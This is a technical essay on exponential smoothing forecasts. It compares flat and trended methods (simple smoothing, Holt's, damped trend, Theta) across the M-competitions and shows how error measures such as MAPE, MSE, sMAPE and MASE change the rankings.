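The starting values had a large effect on which method was selected. Undamped trends made up 15% of the cases with the first set and 30% with the second, yet overall post-sample accuracy was nearly the same. The selected method is therefore a poor guide to how a series behaves. With the first set, 29% of yearly series kept an undamped trend, compared with 5% of monthly series, a pattern that agrees with the 1985 results.

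### Half the slope: the Theta method

The Theta method, which Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos published in 2000, became well known for its accuracy in the M3 competition. Its standard version fits a straight line to the data and builds a second series that lies twice as far from the line as the data do. It extends the line, forecasts the second series by simple smoothing, and averages the two forecasts.

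Hyndman and Billah (2001), in *Unmasking the Theta method*, showed that these forecasts are the same as those from simple smoothing with a drift. The drift is half the slope of the fitted line. To see why, write the line as a + bt, so that the second series is:

zₜ = 2yₜ − (a + bt)

Simple smoothing takes a weighted average, so smoothing z gives twice the smoothed data minus the smoothed line. On a long series, the smoothed line lags the line itself by b(1 − α)/α. If Lₙ is the level from smoothing the original data, the forecast for z is therefore:

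2Lₙ − (a + bn) + b(1 − α)/α

The extended line has the value a + b(n + h). Averaging it with the forecast for z cancels a + bn and leaves:

ŷₙ₊ₕ = Lₙ + (b/2)(h + (1 − α)/α)

The forecast rises by b/2 per period. The other part, (b/2)(1 − α)/α, is exactly the amount by which the level rises when the updating equation includes a drift of b/2, so the two methods agree. For shorter series, *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues, 2026) gives Hyndman and Billah's formula with (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)/α − 1 in place of (1 − α)/α.

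When the true trend is a straight line, the Theta method corrects half of simple smoothing's bias. Unlike the damped-trend forecast, the Theta forecast never levels off, and it removes the same share of the trend whether the trend is strong or weak.

Fiorucci, Pellegrini and colleagues (2016), in *Models for optimising the theta method*, estimate from the data how much of the fitted slope to keep. A parameter θ sets how far the second series lies from the line, and the drift is (1 − 1/θ) times that slope. The method is simple smoothing at θ = 1 and the standard Theta method at θ = 2, and it keeps three-quarters of the slope at θ = 4.

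### Averaging a flat and a trended forecast

Averaging the forecasts of simple smoothing and Holt's method also halves the trend. If the levels are Lˢ and Lᴴ, the average is:

(Lˢ + Lᴴ)/2 + hTₙ/2

The flat forecast has no slope, so an equal-weight average of the two forecasts has half of Holt's slope. Averaging shrinks the trend without requiring a forecaster to estimate the damping parameter φ or decide which method is right.

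For the random walk with drift, both forecasts start from the last observation, and the effect of halving the estimated drift is easy to calculate. The table gives the MSE twelve periods ahead, in units of σ², with the drift estimated from 25 changes.

| True drift | Flat forecast | Average of the two | Full estimated drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 13.44 | 17.76 |
| 0.1σ | 13.44 | 13.80 | 17.76 |
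| 0.2σ | 17.76 | 14.88 | 17.76 |
| 0.3σ | 24.96 | 16.68 | 17.76 |
| 0.4σ | 35.04 | 19.20 | 17.76 |

The average has the lowest MSE of the three when the true drift is between 0.58 and 1.73 times the standard error of its estimate (here, between 0.12σ and 0.35σ). Outside that range it comes second. This may be why a rule as crude as halving every slope can work across a large collection of series. Many trends are hard to tell from zero, and halving is a safe choice for those, though it is a bad one when the drift is many times its standard error.

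### When growth lasts

Damping's main weakness is that it undershoots strong, lasting growth. The next table shows long-run forecast errors on a noiseless line that rises by b each period, with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.2. All figures are multiples of b.

| φ | Estimated trend | Error 1 ahead | Error 12 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (simple smoothing) | not used | 3.33 | 14.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 1.85 | 11.23 |
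| 0.9 | 0.71 | 1.19 | 8.22 |
| 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 2.45 |
| 1 (Holt) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The damping parameter φ shrinks the trend twice, once during updating and again in the forecast. With φ = 0.8, the estimated trend settles at just over half the true trend. The damped forecast for twelve periods ahead is then almost as far off as the flat one.

A good fitting procedure should choose a φ near 1 for such a series. Lewandowski's FORSYS, a commercial system in the 1982 competition, instead damped the trend in every series by an amount that depended on the noise. According to Gardner and McKenzie, its forecasts fell well below the data at long horizons when the trend was strong. Its median errors were low, but a few extremely large errors raised its average.

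A fixed drift can also forecast steady trends better than a damped trend. Gardner and Diaz-Saiz (2008), in *Exponential smoothing in the telecommunications data*, reanalysed the 261 series that Fildes and colleagues had studied, about two-thirds of which decline steadily. With each method's best settings, the MAPE over 18 months was 6.23 for simple smoothing with a freely fitted drift, 6.84 for the damped trend, 7.37 for Holt's method and 7.57 for the Theta method, which keeps half the slope. Half was too little for these series, and a fixed drift worked better than updating the slope, as Holt's method does.

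About a quarter of the series rose early and then declined, which made the fitting procedure damp the later trend too much. Discarding the data from before the turn lowered the damped trend's MAPE from 7.82 to 7.24 when the procedure minimised squared errors. Minimising absolute errors instead, which reduced the influence of outliers, lowered it to 6.84.

A short history does not always justify heavy damping. Armstrong, Green and Graefe recommended shrinking the trend towards zero, or averaging it with trends from similar series, whenever the forecast horizon is longer than the history. Gardner considers this too cautious and cites forecasts of how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers will redeem. Mergers and changes to the redemption rules often leave only a short relevant history, even when there are strong reasons to expect growth throughout the forecast period.

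## What the 1982 M-competition found

Much of the case for flat forecasts comes from the M-competition, which Spyros Makridakis organised. Simple smoothing did well one period ahead and on monthly data, but poorly on yearly data. Whether it beat Holt's method overall depends on the measure of error and on a fault in how the competition initialised Holt's method.

### From 111 series to 1,001

Before 1979, most academic forecasters, including Makridakis, thought the most accurate technique was the Box-Jenkins method, in which an analyst picks an ARIMA model for each series. That year Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared methods on 111 series and concluded that complex methods were not necessarily more accurate than simple ones. In the commentary edited by Armstrong and Lusk, Makridakis recalled that friends who saw a draft asked, "do you really want to publish this stuff?" After publication,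 critics blamed the poor Box-Jenkins results on how he had applied the method.

Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982), in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, took up suggestions from a Royal Statistical Society discussion of the 1979 paper. This time specialists ran the methods, and the forecasts reached further ahead, up to 6 periods for yearly series, 8 for quarterly and 18 for monthly. Each method that covered all 1,001 series produced 13,816 forecasts, from a single origin per series.

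The data came from companies (302 series), industries (236), national economies (319) and population statistics (144). Makridakis and colleagues chose the series to cover a wide range, so they are not a random sample. Simple smoothing, Holt's method and 19 other methods were applied to all 1,001 series. Three others, which were more elaborate, were applied only to every ninth series from the fourth onwards, 111 in total. One of these, Box-Jenkins, took over an hour per series.

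Makridakis and colleagues reported five measures of accuracy: the MAPE, the median absolute percentage error, the MSE, each method's average rank among its competitors, and "percentage better", which counts how often one method beats another, regardless of the margin. The best method often differed from one measure to another. MOFC's *M1 competition*, a summary from a forecasting centre at the University of Nicosia, lists this as one of the study's four main conclusions.

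### Yearly and monthly series

Makridakis and colleagues found that simple smoothing did poorly on yearly series and got worse as the horizon lengthened. They explained that yearly series often have strong trends, which simple smoothing ignores. Holt's method was among the best on these series.

The ranking changed on monthly series, where simple smoothing, applied after removing the seasonal pattern, did relatively better than Box-Jenkins and several other methods that project a trend. Makridakis and colleagues suspected that some of the sophisticated methods extrapolated too much trend and so forecast too high.

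In one of the 1983 commentaries, the business forecaster Robert McLaughlin calculated how much of the movement in the subset's 68 monthly series each method had predicted. A forecast of no change from the latest month had a MAPE of 20.0 over horizons of 1 to 12 months. The best of the 15 methods he listed was the adaptive version of simple smoothing, whose forecasts are also flat apart from the seasonal pattern. It removed 38% of that error, leaving a MAPE of about 12.4.

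Most of that 38% came from seasonality. When McLaughlin adjusted the no-change forecast for seasonality as well, only six of the 15 methods beat it. Over a single year, then, these monthly series contained little predictable movement beyond the seasonal pattern, so a trend estimate could add little accuracy.

Which method is most accurate depends as much on the mix of series as on their frequency. Robust Trend was the most accurate method on the 261 telecommunications series from earlier sections, most of which decline steadily. A later paper, *Generalising about univariate forecasting methods*, reports that simple smoothing and the damped trend were both more accurate than Robust Trend on the 1,001 competition series.

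### How a bad start hurt Holt's method

At long horizons, the published results for Holt's method were worse than they should have been. Makridakis and colleagues had set the starting level and trend by backcasting. They began the backward pass at the last observation, with a trend equal to the average change over the last four observations. Gardner and McKenzie found that the initial forecasts were often negative, which distorted the fitting.

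For example, suppose a monthly series ends at 100 after rising by 3 a month for the last few months. Extending that trend back 60 months gives a starting level of −80. The backward pass corrects the trend, but perhaps not enough if the smoothing constants are small.

When Gardner and McKenzie restarted Holt's method from a regression line, its MAPE stayed at 8.7 one period ahead but fell from 48.3 to 24.8 eighteen months ahead.

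By the end of a series the level has usually caught up with the data, so the one-step forecasts hardly suffered. The longer forecasts probably suffered because of the smoothing constants. When the starting level is far below the data, a search will favour large constants because they close the gap quickly, as in the earlier example with six observations. Large constants also leave a noisy trend at the forecast origin, which adds far more error at 18 months than at one.

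The fault seriously affected only a minority of series. The median error over all horizons was 8.8 both before and after the restart, and at 18 months it fell only from 13.6 to 13.0. Fewer than 30 series, each with an error 500 points too large, could account for the 23.5-point change in the mean over 617 monthly series. The 111-series subset can have included few of the badly affected series, because its 18-month MAPE fell only from 35.2 to 32.5.

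Makridakis had tried a different remedy for long horizons, fitting Holt's constants separately for each horizon up to 18 periods ahead. According to the 1983 reply, this made little difference to accuracy on the 1,001 series. That seems to count against tuning for the horizon of interest, but the same starting values may have made those fits worse too, since the reply appeared two years before Gardner and McKenzie's correction.

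Each entry in the competition combined a rule for starting values, a way of estimating the trend and a treatment of the seasons, so a poor score did not show which component was at fault. Armstrong and Lusk warned about this before anyone had published a diagnosis, and they urged later researchers to test the components separately.

### The two methods by horizon

A fair comparison therefore needs better starting values for Holt's method. In their 1991 study of starting values and loss functions, Makridakis and Hibon reran both methods on the 1,001 series, fitting the constants by minimizing squared error. The table compares the MAPEs they got with least-squares starting values to the two earlier sets of MAPEs for Holt's method.

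| Horizon | Simple, 1991 | Holt, 1991 | Holt, as published in 1982 | Holt, restarted in 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 12.8 |
| 6 | 19.7 | 21.3 | 21.6 | 19.7 |
| 8 | 18.0 | 22.7 | 24.8 | 20.0 |
| 12 | 16.9 | 21.3 | 23.9 | 19.9 |
| 18 | 26.1 | 33.6 | 48.3 | 24.8 |
| All horizons | 17.0 | 19.8 | 22.9 | 18.1 |

Simple smoothing and Holt's method are about equally accurate one period ahead. Holt's method is slightly more accurate at three periods, but simple smoothing is clearly more accurate at eight and twelve, even compared with the 1985 version of Holt's method.

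This doesn't contradict what Makridakis and colleagues said about simple smoothing at long horizons, because they were describing yearly data. Yearly series drop out of the table after six periods and quarterly series after eight, so the rows for 12 and 18 periods contain only monthly series, on which flat forecasts had also done well at shorter horizons. The changing mix also explains why simple smoothing appears to get more accurate between six and twelve periods ahead. The table can't show how either method's accuracy changes with the horizon on a fixed set of series.

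The 18-month results are the hardest to interpret because simple smoothing beats Holt's method by 7.5 points within the 1991 study but loses to the 1985 version of Holt's method by 1.3 points. The 1991 errors may be higher in general at this horizon, since the damped trend also did worse there than in 1985 (27.4 against 21.7). One possible reason is that the two studies searched different ranges of constants. Makridakis and Hibon let the trend correction be any fraction of the error between 0 and 1, while Gardner and McKenzie kept it at or below the level correction. The comparison within the 1991 study is safer, and it favours simple smoothing.

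Makridakis and Hibon found that starting values rarely matter, except for Holt's method more than six periods ahead. With the constants fitted by squared error, Holt's MAPE over all horizons ranged from 18.7 to 22.8 across seven ways of choosing the starting values. For simple smoothing, the choice changed the average MAPE by only about a tenth of a point. On short or erratic series, a method with no starting trend avoids one source of error.

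Three sets of figures for Holt's method on the same data also raise the question of whether the original papers described their methods fully enough. Boylan (2016) discussed this in a conference talk on reproducing the competition's results for simple methods, including simple smoothing and Holt's.

The MAPE favours flat forecasts when a series is growing. If the values are positive, a forecast that is too low can't be wrong by more than 100%, but one that is too high can be wrong by any amount. Simple smoothing tends to forecast too low on a growing series, while Holt's method forecasts too high when growth slows. This asymmetry may explain some of simple smoothing's lead at eight and twelve periods.

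### Gardner's exception

In Armstrong and Lusk's 1983 commentary, Gardner drew a different lesson from the competition. Gardner judged simple smoothing a good choice for forecasts one period ahead on every criterion except the MSE, on which the methods with a trend did better. Gardner saw "no apparent penalty" for using Holt's method on every series, and thought it gave some protection if a trend developed later.

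The exception matters because Gardner considered the MSE one of the two measures worth relying on, along with the median percentage error. It was the only one of the competition's five measures that gave extra weight to large errors, which for many users do the most harm. A factory can cover a small shortfall with overtime or subcontractors, but it can't add buildings and machines at short notice, so if demand far exceeds the forecast, the firm loses customers before it can expand. If demand falls far below the forecast, output may drop below the break-even point. A manager on a fixed budget faces a similar difficulty.

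These methods were most commonly used for inventory control. Firms base their safety stocks, the extra units they hold against unexpected demand, directly on the variability of forecast errors, which they measure by the MSE or an equivalent. Practitioners in a 1982 survey by Carbone and Armstrong also ranked the MSE as the most important measure of accuracy, and Makridakis agreed that the MSE suits inventories.

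Gardner's advice is sound for forecasts one period ahead, where both methods have a MAPE of 8.7. A firm that reforecasts every month and looks only one month ahead would have lost no accuracy on that measure by using Holt's method throughout. The advice is harder to defend for longer forecasts, because at twelve months even the 1985 version of Holt's method has a MAPE three points above simple smoothing's.

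The competition's single forecast origin is another reason for caution about small differences. David Pack, another commentator, applied one model to a well-known series of airline passenger numbers and forecast from seven successive months. The MSE for forecasts 13 to 24 months ahead was almost five times as large from the worst origin as from the best. Averaging over horizons helps less than one would expect, because errors from the same origin tend to be large or small together.

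Robert Carbone and Allan Andersen, two of the competition's participants, checked whether using a single forecast origin had affected the results. They used Box-Jenkins and an automatic method called AEP to make 1,528 one-step forecasts from successive origins on the 111 series. With one origin per series, the MAPE had been 10.3 for Box-Jenkins and 9.8 for AEP. With many origins, it was 9.8 for Box-Jenkins and 10.2 for AEP. Carbone considered these differences minor. The order of the two methods reversed, so a gap of half a point on the subset is too small to rank them.

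### Pooling squared errors

The main problem with Gardner's exception is how the competition calculated the MSE. Makridakis and colleagues averaged squared errors over all the series, each in its own units. Michael Geurts objected that this lets a few series dominate. An average over the unemployment rate and gross national product, for instance, favours whichever method forecasts gross national product better. Paul Newbold made the same point by imagining some of the series multiplied by 1,000. Their squared errors would grow a millionfold, which could change how the methods rank even though the forecasts would be no better or worse.

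For example, suppose method A has a root mean squared error of 10 on each of 1,000 series, and method B has 11. On one further series, recorded in much smaller units, A has 60,000 and B has 50,000. The pooled MSE is about 3.60 million for A and 2.50 million for B. B's pooled MSE is 31% lower even though B is less accurate on 1,000 of the 1,001 series.

The real collection was about this lopsided. When Makridakis and Hibon computed pooled MSEs for their 1991 study, leaving out as few as six series often reduced the average by a factor of 10,000, which means those six accounted for about 99.99% of the total squared error. They called the measure inappropriate for such comparisons, citing Chatfield's 1988 article *Apples, oranges and mean square error*, and left the MSE tables out of their paper.

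The 1982 results show signs of the same instability. AEP had one of the best average MSEs on all 1,001 series and one of the worst on the subset of 111, while its results on the other four measures were more consistent. Gardner noted that Brown's one-constant method beat Holt's on MSE in the full collection and lost to it in the subset. If a few series determine the average, the result depends heavily on whether the sample includes them.

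The 1991 study shows how scale can affect the comparison of simple smoothing with Holt's method. With least-squares starting values and constants fitted by squared error, simple smoothing had the lower MAPE, 17.0 against 19.8. But Holt's method had a mean absolute error about a fifth lower, 12,400 against 15,400, when pooled across series in their original units. The two measures used the same forecasts and differed only in how they weighted the series. Squaring the errors would have given much more weight to the series with the largest numbers.

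A likely explanation is that Holt's method did better on a few series with very large values. These may well have been national totals that grew steadily, where a flat forecast lags badly. This would also explain why the competition's combined forecast, a plain average of six methods, had a higher pooled MSE than the trend methods it included. That result surprised Gardner, who traced it to simple smoothing and its adaptive version, the two flat forecasts among the six.

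Gardner's defence of squared error and Geurts's objection to pooling are compatible. A large error in the forecast for one product can be costly, so the MSE is a sensible measure for that product. This does not justify adding the squared errors for a paint manufacturer's sales to those for a national economy. Gardner conceded that the pooled figures were hard to interpret and suggested grouping series with similar levels.

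Makridakis replied that every average has problems and that accountants add up tables, chairs and refrigerators all the time. But accountants first convert everything to money. A company could likewise convert each product's errors into costs to get a meaningful total, but the competition's series had no common unit.

Several contributors knew of measures that avoid the problem. Geurts recommended the U statistic from the 1979 study, a ratio with the MSE in the numerator. Newbold had compared methods in pairs, using the ratio of their MSEs on each series. Robert Fildes, one of the competition's authors, preferred the geometric mean, which multiplies the MSEs of N series and takes the Nth root. With this measure, changing the units of one series changes every method's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. In the invented case above, method B's geometric mean is 21% higher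 than A's, which reflects its record on nearly all the series.

The choice of error measure changed at least one conclusion. Bayesian forecasting, which Fildes had run, had the lowest average MSE in the competition on both the full collection and the subset, but Fildes reported that it did not outperform exponential smoothing on the geometric measure.

Gardner's exception is therefore weak evidence that Holt's method has the lower MSE on a typical series, and it is no evidence that simple smoothing does. Simple smoothing's good one-step results on the MAPE, the median and the ranks don't settle the question, because those measures don't penalise large errors as the MSE does. To answer it, one would compute the ratio of the two methods' MSEs on each series and look at how the ratios are distributed. The International Institute of Forecasters provides both collections of series and the forecasts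 from each method on its public download page, *M-Competition*.

### The argument over automatic forecasting

Newbold's more basic complaint was that in 22 of the competition's 24 approaches, a computer produced the forecasts without anyone looking at the series. Newbold doubted that competent forecasters work this way, since they know something about the subject and plot the data first, if only to look for outliers. Averages over hundreds of unrelated series teach them little about the one they are forecasting. Newbold wanted researchers to focus on detailed case studies, and hoped that this would be the competition "to end all forecasting competitions".

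The participants answered that automatic forecasting is often the only kind available. Fildes pointed to inventory systems that need weekly forecasts for many thousands of products, where giving each one individual attention would cost more than it saved. Makridakis imagined a manufacturer with about a thousand items and inventory costs of half a billion dollars a year. A 10% reduction would save $50 million, so even a modestly better automatic method would be worthwhile.

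Carbone added that automatic runs compare the methods and exclude the skill of the people using them. In a separate study, Carbone and colleagues had found no improvement in accuracy from expertise in a sophisticated method, individual analysis of each series, or adjusting the forecasts by judgement. Makridakis also doubted that case studies would settle anything. When Chatfield and Prothero published one in 1973 using the Box-Jenkins method, the discussants accused them of misapplying the method.

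Newbold also argued that formal statistical tests make no sense on series that aren't a random sample. Fildes replied that agricultural researchers don't use random fields or random bags of fertiliser either. They assume that the differences they can't control are unimportant. That assumption is doubtful for the choice between simple smoothing and Holt's method, because the result depends heavily on how many of the series have lasting trends.

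I think the participants are more convincing than Newbold that the competition tested a realistic way of working, at least for these two methods, because firms do run simple smoothing and Holt's method on thousands of products without looking at each one. But the faulty starting values support Newbold. Anyone who had plotted a few of the worst series with their fitted values would have seen fitted sales or populations starting below zero.

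## What later competitions add

Makridakis's later competitions used many more series than the 1982 one, and their error measures put every series on a common scale. In M4, held in 2018, simple smoothing beat Holt's method on one official measure and lost to it on the other, and methods that keep only part of the trend beat both. Neither measure used squared errors. M5, held in 2020, used squared errors, but on retail sales, which are a poor test of whether to include a trend.

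### M3 and the symmetric percentage error

The M3 competition, which Makridakis and Hibon (2000) report in *The M3-Competition*, covered 3,003 series: 645 yearly, 756 quarterly, 1,428 monthly and 174 others. The forecasts ran 6 periods ahead for yearly series, 8 for quarterly and 18 for monthly. Some histories were short, with minimum lengths of 14 observations for yearly series and 48 for monthly ones, according to the organisers' page *M3 competition* (University of Nicosia).

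One of M3's five measures was the symmetric MAPE, or sMAPE. For positive data it is the average over the forecast periods of:

200 × |yₜ − ŷₜ| / (yₜ + ŷₜ)

The sMAPE can't exceed 200, so one absurd forecast distorts it less than it distorts the MAPE. Despite being called symmetric, it favours forecasts that are too high, as Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) point out in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 120 scores 18.2 and a forecast of 80 scores 22.2, whereas the MAPE gives both 20. The sMAPE therefore penalises Holt's method less than the MAPE does when growth slows and its forecasts overshoot.

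The *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021), a public collection of data sets with benchmark results, reports a mean sMAPE on M3's yearly series of 17.8 for simple smoothing and 16.8 for the Theta method, which keeps half the fitted slope. The medians are 12.4 and 11.5. The yearly series evidently contained some usable trend, but this comparison can't show whether Holt's full slope would have lowered or raised the error.

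Differences of this size can depend on where the data end. Castle and colleagues removed the last observation from every M3 series and repeated their forecasts. Theta's yearly sMAPE rose from 16.72 to 17.07, while that of a closely related method, which halves the average growth rate, fell from 16.10 to 15.61.

### M4 by frequency

*The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compares 61 forecasting methods on 100,000 series. The organisers' benchmarks included simple smoothing, Holt's method and the damped trend. For these three, they seasonally adjusted a series first if a test found a seasonal pattern.

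Löning and Király reran these benchmarks in Python for *Forecasting with sktime* (2020) and reported how far their results differed from the originals. The table gives the competition's original sMAPEs, which you can recover by subtracting those differences from their results. Each figure is the average over all horizons up to the one shown.

| Frequency | Series | Longest horizon | Simple | Holt | Damped |
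|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 6 | 16.40 | 16.35 | 15.20 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 8 | 10.60 | 10.91 | 10.24 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 18 | 13.62 | 14.81 | 13.47 |
| Weekly | 359 | 13 | 9.01 | 9.71 | 8.87 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 14 | 3.05 | 3.07 | 3.06 |
| Hourly | 414 | 48 | 18.09 | 29.25 | 19.27 |
| All | 100,000 | | 13.09 | 13.77 | 12.66 |

Monthly series account for more than four-fifths of simple smoothing's overall lead over Holt's method. The two methods perform equally well on yearly series, as do all three methods on daily series. Holt's method does worst on hourly data, where it projects a trend up to 48 periods ahead. There are only 414 hourly series, but they account for about 7% of the overall lead.

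The yearly tie is fragile because Holt's results depend on the software. In Löning and Király's rerun, Holt's sMAPE rose from 16.35 to 17.02 on yearly data and from 14.81 to 15.39 on monthly data, while simple smoothing's scores barely changed. They suggest that the optimisation routines, differences between the algorithms, or bugs may be responsible, and note that the Python package they used seems to return wrong forecasts in a few cases. As in the 1982 competition, more could go wrong in fitting Holt's method because it has more to estimate.

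### The ranking reverses under MASE

M4's other official measure was the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. It divides the average absolute forecast error by the average absolute change in the data used for fitting:

MASE = (average of |yₜ − ŷₜ| over the forecast periods) / (average of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| in-sample)

Here m is the number of periods in a seasonal cycle, or 1 if there is no such cycle. The next table gives both measures for the whole competition, again with the original forecasts. The last column ranks each method by sMAPE on every series, among the 12 methods that Löning and Király compared, and averages the ranks.

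| Method | sMAPE | MASE | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple smoothing | 13.09 | 1.89 | 6.70 |
| Holt's method | 13.77 | 1.77 | 5.78 |
| Damped trend | 12.66 | 1.68 | 5.64 |
| Average of these three | 12.55 | 1.66 | 5.45 |
| Theta | 12.31 | 1.70 | 5.44 |

Holt's method does better than simple smoothing on MASE. M4 ranked its entries by the overall weighted average (OWA), which divides each of two error measures by the score of a seasonally adjusted no-change forecast and averages the two ratios. The OWA is 0.975 for simple smoothing and 0.971 for Holt's method, practically a tie.

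When ranked by sMAPE, Holt's method is almost a full place higher than simple smoothing on the typical series, even though its mean sMAPE is worse. This suggests that Holt's method is often the more accurate of the two but has larger errors when it does badly.

Every method in the table that keeps part of the trend beats both simple smoothing and Holt's method on all three criteria. Gardner concluded in 2005 that a damped trend applied to every series was still difficult to beat. In M4, a plain average of the three smoothing methods beat it, but only by about 1% on each measure. Theta beat the damped trend on sMAPE but did slightly worse on MASE.

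### Why growing series weigh more in the MASE

The two measures disagree because MASE gives yearly series more weight than sMAPE does. Holt's MASE was about 3.5 on yearly series and 1.0 on monthly ones, while its sMAPEs were 16.4 and 14.8. Yearly series make up 23% of the collection but contribute 27% of Holt's overall sMAPE and about 46% of its overall MASE.

Part of the reason is the length of the forecast. For a yearly series, the denominator is the average error when the previous value is used to forecast one year ahead, while the numerator averages errors up to six years ahead. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), a guide to common pitfalls, warns that scaled errors are often far above 1 at long horizons because forecasting one step ahead is easier.

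Steady growth raises the MASE further. If a series grows by a constant percentage, its yearly increases get larger, so the average past change is smaller than the current one. In a simulation by Castle and colleagues, designed to resemble M4's yearly data, Theta had an sMAPE of 16.6 and a MASE of 4.0 on series with 28 observations. They then generated 250 observations per series but gave Theta only the last 40. The sMAPE was almost the same, at 17.1, but the MASE rose to 23.3, because its denominator now included changes from when the values were much smaller.

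Erratic series have the opposite effect. Their past changes are large, so even a bad forecast has a modest MASE, while its percentage error can be very high. Two invented series are enough to reverse the ranking. The first has 30 yearly values growing by exactly 5% a year, and the forecasts cover the next six years. The flat forecast repeats the last value, and the trended one adds the latest yearly increase each year. The second series has no trend, and its average past change is 20. Its next value is 100. Simple smoothing forecasts 115, and Holt's method forecasts 140.

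| Series | Flat: sMAPE | Trended: sMAPE | Flat: MASE | Trended: MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 17.0 | 1.9 | 7.29 | 0.91 |
| Erratic, no trend | 14.0 | 33.3 | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| Average | 15.5 | 17.6 | 4.02 | 1.45 |

The flat forecast has the lower average sMAPE, while the trended forecast has a much lower average MASE. Both averages are correct, but each depends on how many series of each kind the collection contains. M4's results are consistent with this pattern, since most of Holt's disadvantage on sMAPE came from the monthly series, which MASE weights less.

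### One year ahead

The M4 scores so far are all averages over several horizons. Castle and colleagues made one-step forecasts for the yearly M3 and M4 series from each of twelve successive origins. With a few exceptions, Theta was more accurate than repeating the last observation, by both sMAPE and MASE.

On M4's yearly series, repeating the last observation (simple smoothing with α = 1) is about as accurate as simple smoothing with a fitted α. Their sMAPEs over six years are 16.34 and 16.40, so the first is a reasonable stand-in for the second. The result suggests that half the trend was usually worth including even one year ahead. In the 1982 results, by contrast, simple smoothing and Holt's method did equally well one period ahead, but those figures mixed yearly, quarterly and monthly series.

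The ranking of the methods also changed from one forecast origin to another. Average errors varied about as much between origins in M4 as in M3, although M4 had 23,000 yearly series and M3 only 645. A likely explanation is that events such as recessions affect many series at once, so adding more series does not average out their effects.

### What squared errors might show

The M3 and M4 results can't show which method has the lower MSE, because the sMAPE and the MASE both use absolute errors. The median of the possible outcomes minimizes expected absolute error, while the mean minimizes expected squared error. Squaring also gives more weight to the horizons with larger errors. If a forecast's error grows in proportion to the horizon, the last 6 of 18 months account for 54% of the total absolute error and 69% of the total squared error.

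The squared counterpart of the MASE is the root mean squared scaled error, or RMSSE:

RMSSE = √(mean squared forecast error / mean squared in-sample change)

The RMSSE scales errors within each series, so a few series recorded in large units can't dominate the average as they did in 1982. However, researchers generally reserve it for other data. *On Forecast Stability* (2023) uses the MASE for the monthly M3 and M4 series and the RMSSE for retail sales, and describes this as standard practice.

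The original M4 forecasts are public, so an RMSSE analysis would not require new ones. But it would still give extra weight to series that grow steadily. In the invented example, the flat forecast of the growing series has an RMSSE of 7.6, close to its MASE of 7.3. Newbold's ratio of the two methods' MSEs on each series would be a better guide.

The simulation by Castle and colleagues offers indirect evidence about yearly series. The logarithm of each simulated series follows a random walk with drift, plus occasional large shocks, and the simulated growth rates closely match the average and spread of those in M4's yearly data. The drift varies across series, with a mean of 3% a year and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the size of the random steps varies too.

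For yearly series like M4's with 28 observations, the break-even rule for a random walk with drift implies that the drift is too small to be worth estimating in a little over a quarter of cases. Across all these series, ignoring the drift adds about four times as much squared error as estimating it from the whole history. Most of them should therefore have a lower MSE, at least in logarithms, with a drift than with a flat forecast. The advantage would be smaller for Holt's method because it discounts old data.

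That calculation does not extend to monthly series. Holt's method had the higher sMAPE on those series, and squaring the errors gives more weight to the most distant months, where both Holt's trend errors and a flat forecast's bias matter most.

### M5 and retail sales

Entrants in M5 forecast unit sales at Walmart 28 days ahead. The 42,840 series formed a hierarchy, from individual products in individual stores up to total sales, and *M5 accuracy competition* reports 30,490 forecasts at the lowest level. M5 scored the forecasts with a version of the RMSSE.

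The organisers used squared errors because many products sell nothing on most days. The median of a day's sales is therefore often zero, and a measure that uses absolute errors can favour a forecast of no sales. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, chose the RMSSE for a similar reason.

In *Foundation or Formula*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) show how strong this effect can be. They simulated products with no sales in about 70% of periods and forecast 12 periods ahead. Always forecasting zero, which would lead a shop never to restock, had a MASE of 0.67 to 0.72, depending on the length of the history, while forecasting the average of past sales had 0.92 to 0.98. The average did better on the RMSSE, with 0.69 to 0.74 compared with 0.79 to 0.83 for zero.

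M5 therefore used a suitable measure, but daily product sales contain very little trend over 28 days. Suppose a product sells one unit a day on average, with a standard deviation of one unit, and its sales grow by 10% a year. The trend is then about 0.0003 units a day. If sales follow a straight line with noise, Holt's method with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.05 only matches the flat forecast's MSE when the slope is about 200 times as large for forecasts one day ahead, and over 100 times as large for forecasts 28 days ahead. A flat forecast should have the lower MSE for nearly all such products, including many that are growing fast by a retailer's standards.

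Adding up sales across products or stores reduces the relative noise, but the trend may still be weak. *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2020) compared six business forecasting contests with M3 and M4. Highly aggregated sales and restaurant visits had weaker trends than most M4 series and were harder to predict. Unit sales by product and store also had weak trends, while visits to Wikipedia pages had stronger ones. In four of the six contests, more than 98% of the series had some periods with no sales or visits. M4 had excluded such series.

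M4's evidence in favour of a trend may therefore carry over poorly to a retailer's stock system. Testing this on the M5 data would require fitting simple smoothing and Holt's method separately, using the same procedure, and comparing their RMSSEs at each level of the hierarchy. The score of an automatic exponential smoothing program would not test this, because the program can choose a trend for some series and not others.

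### Pretrained forecasting models

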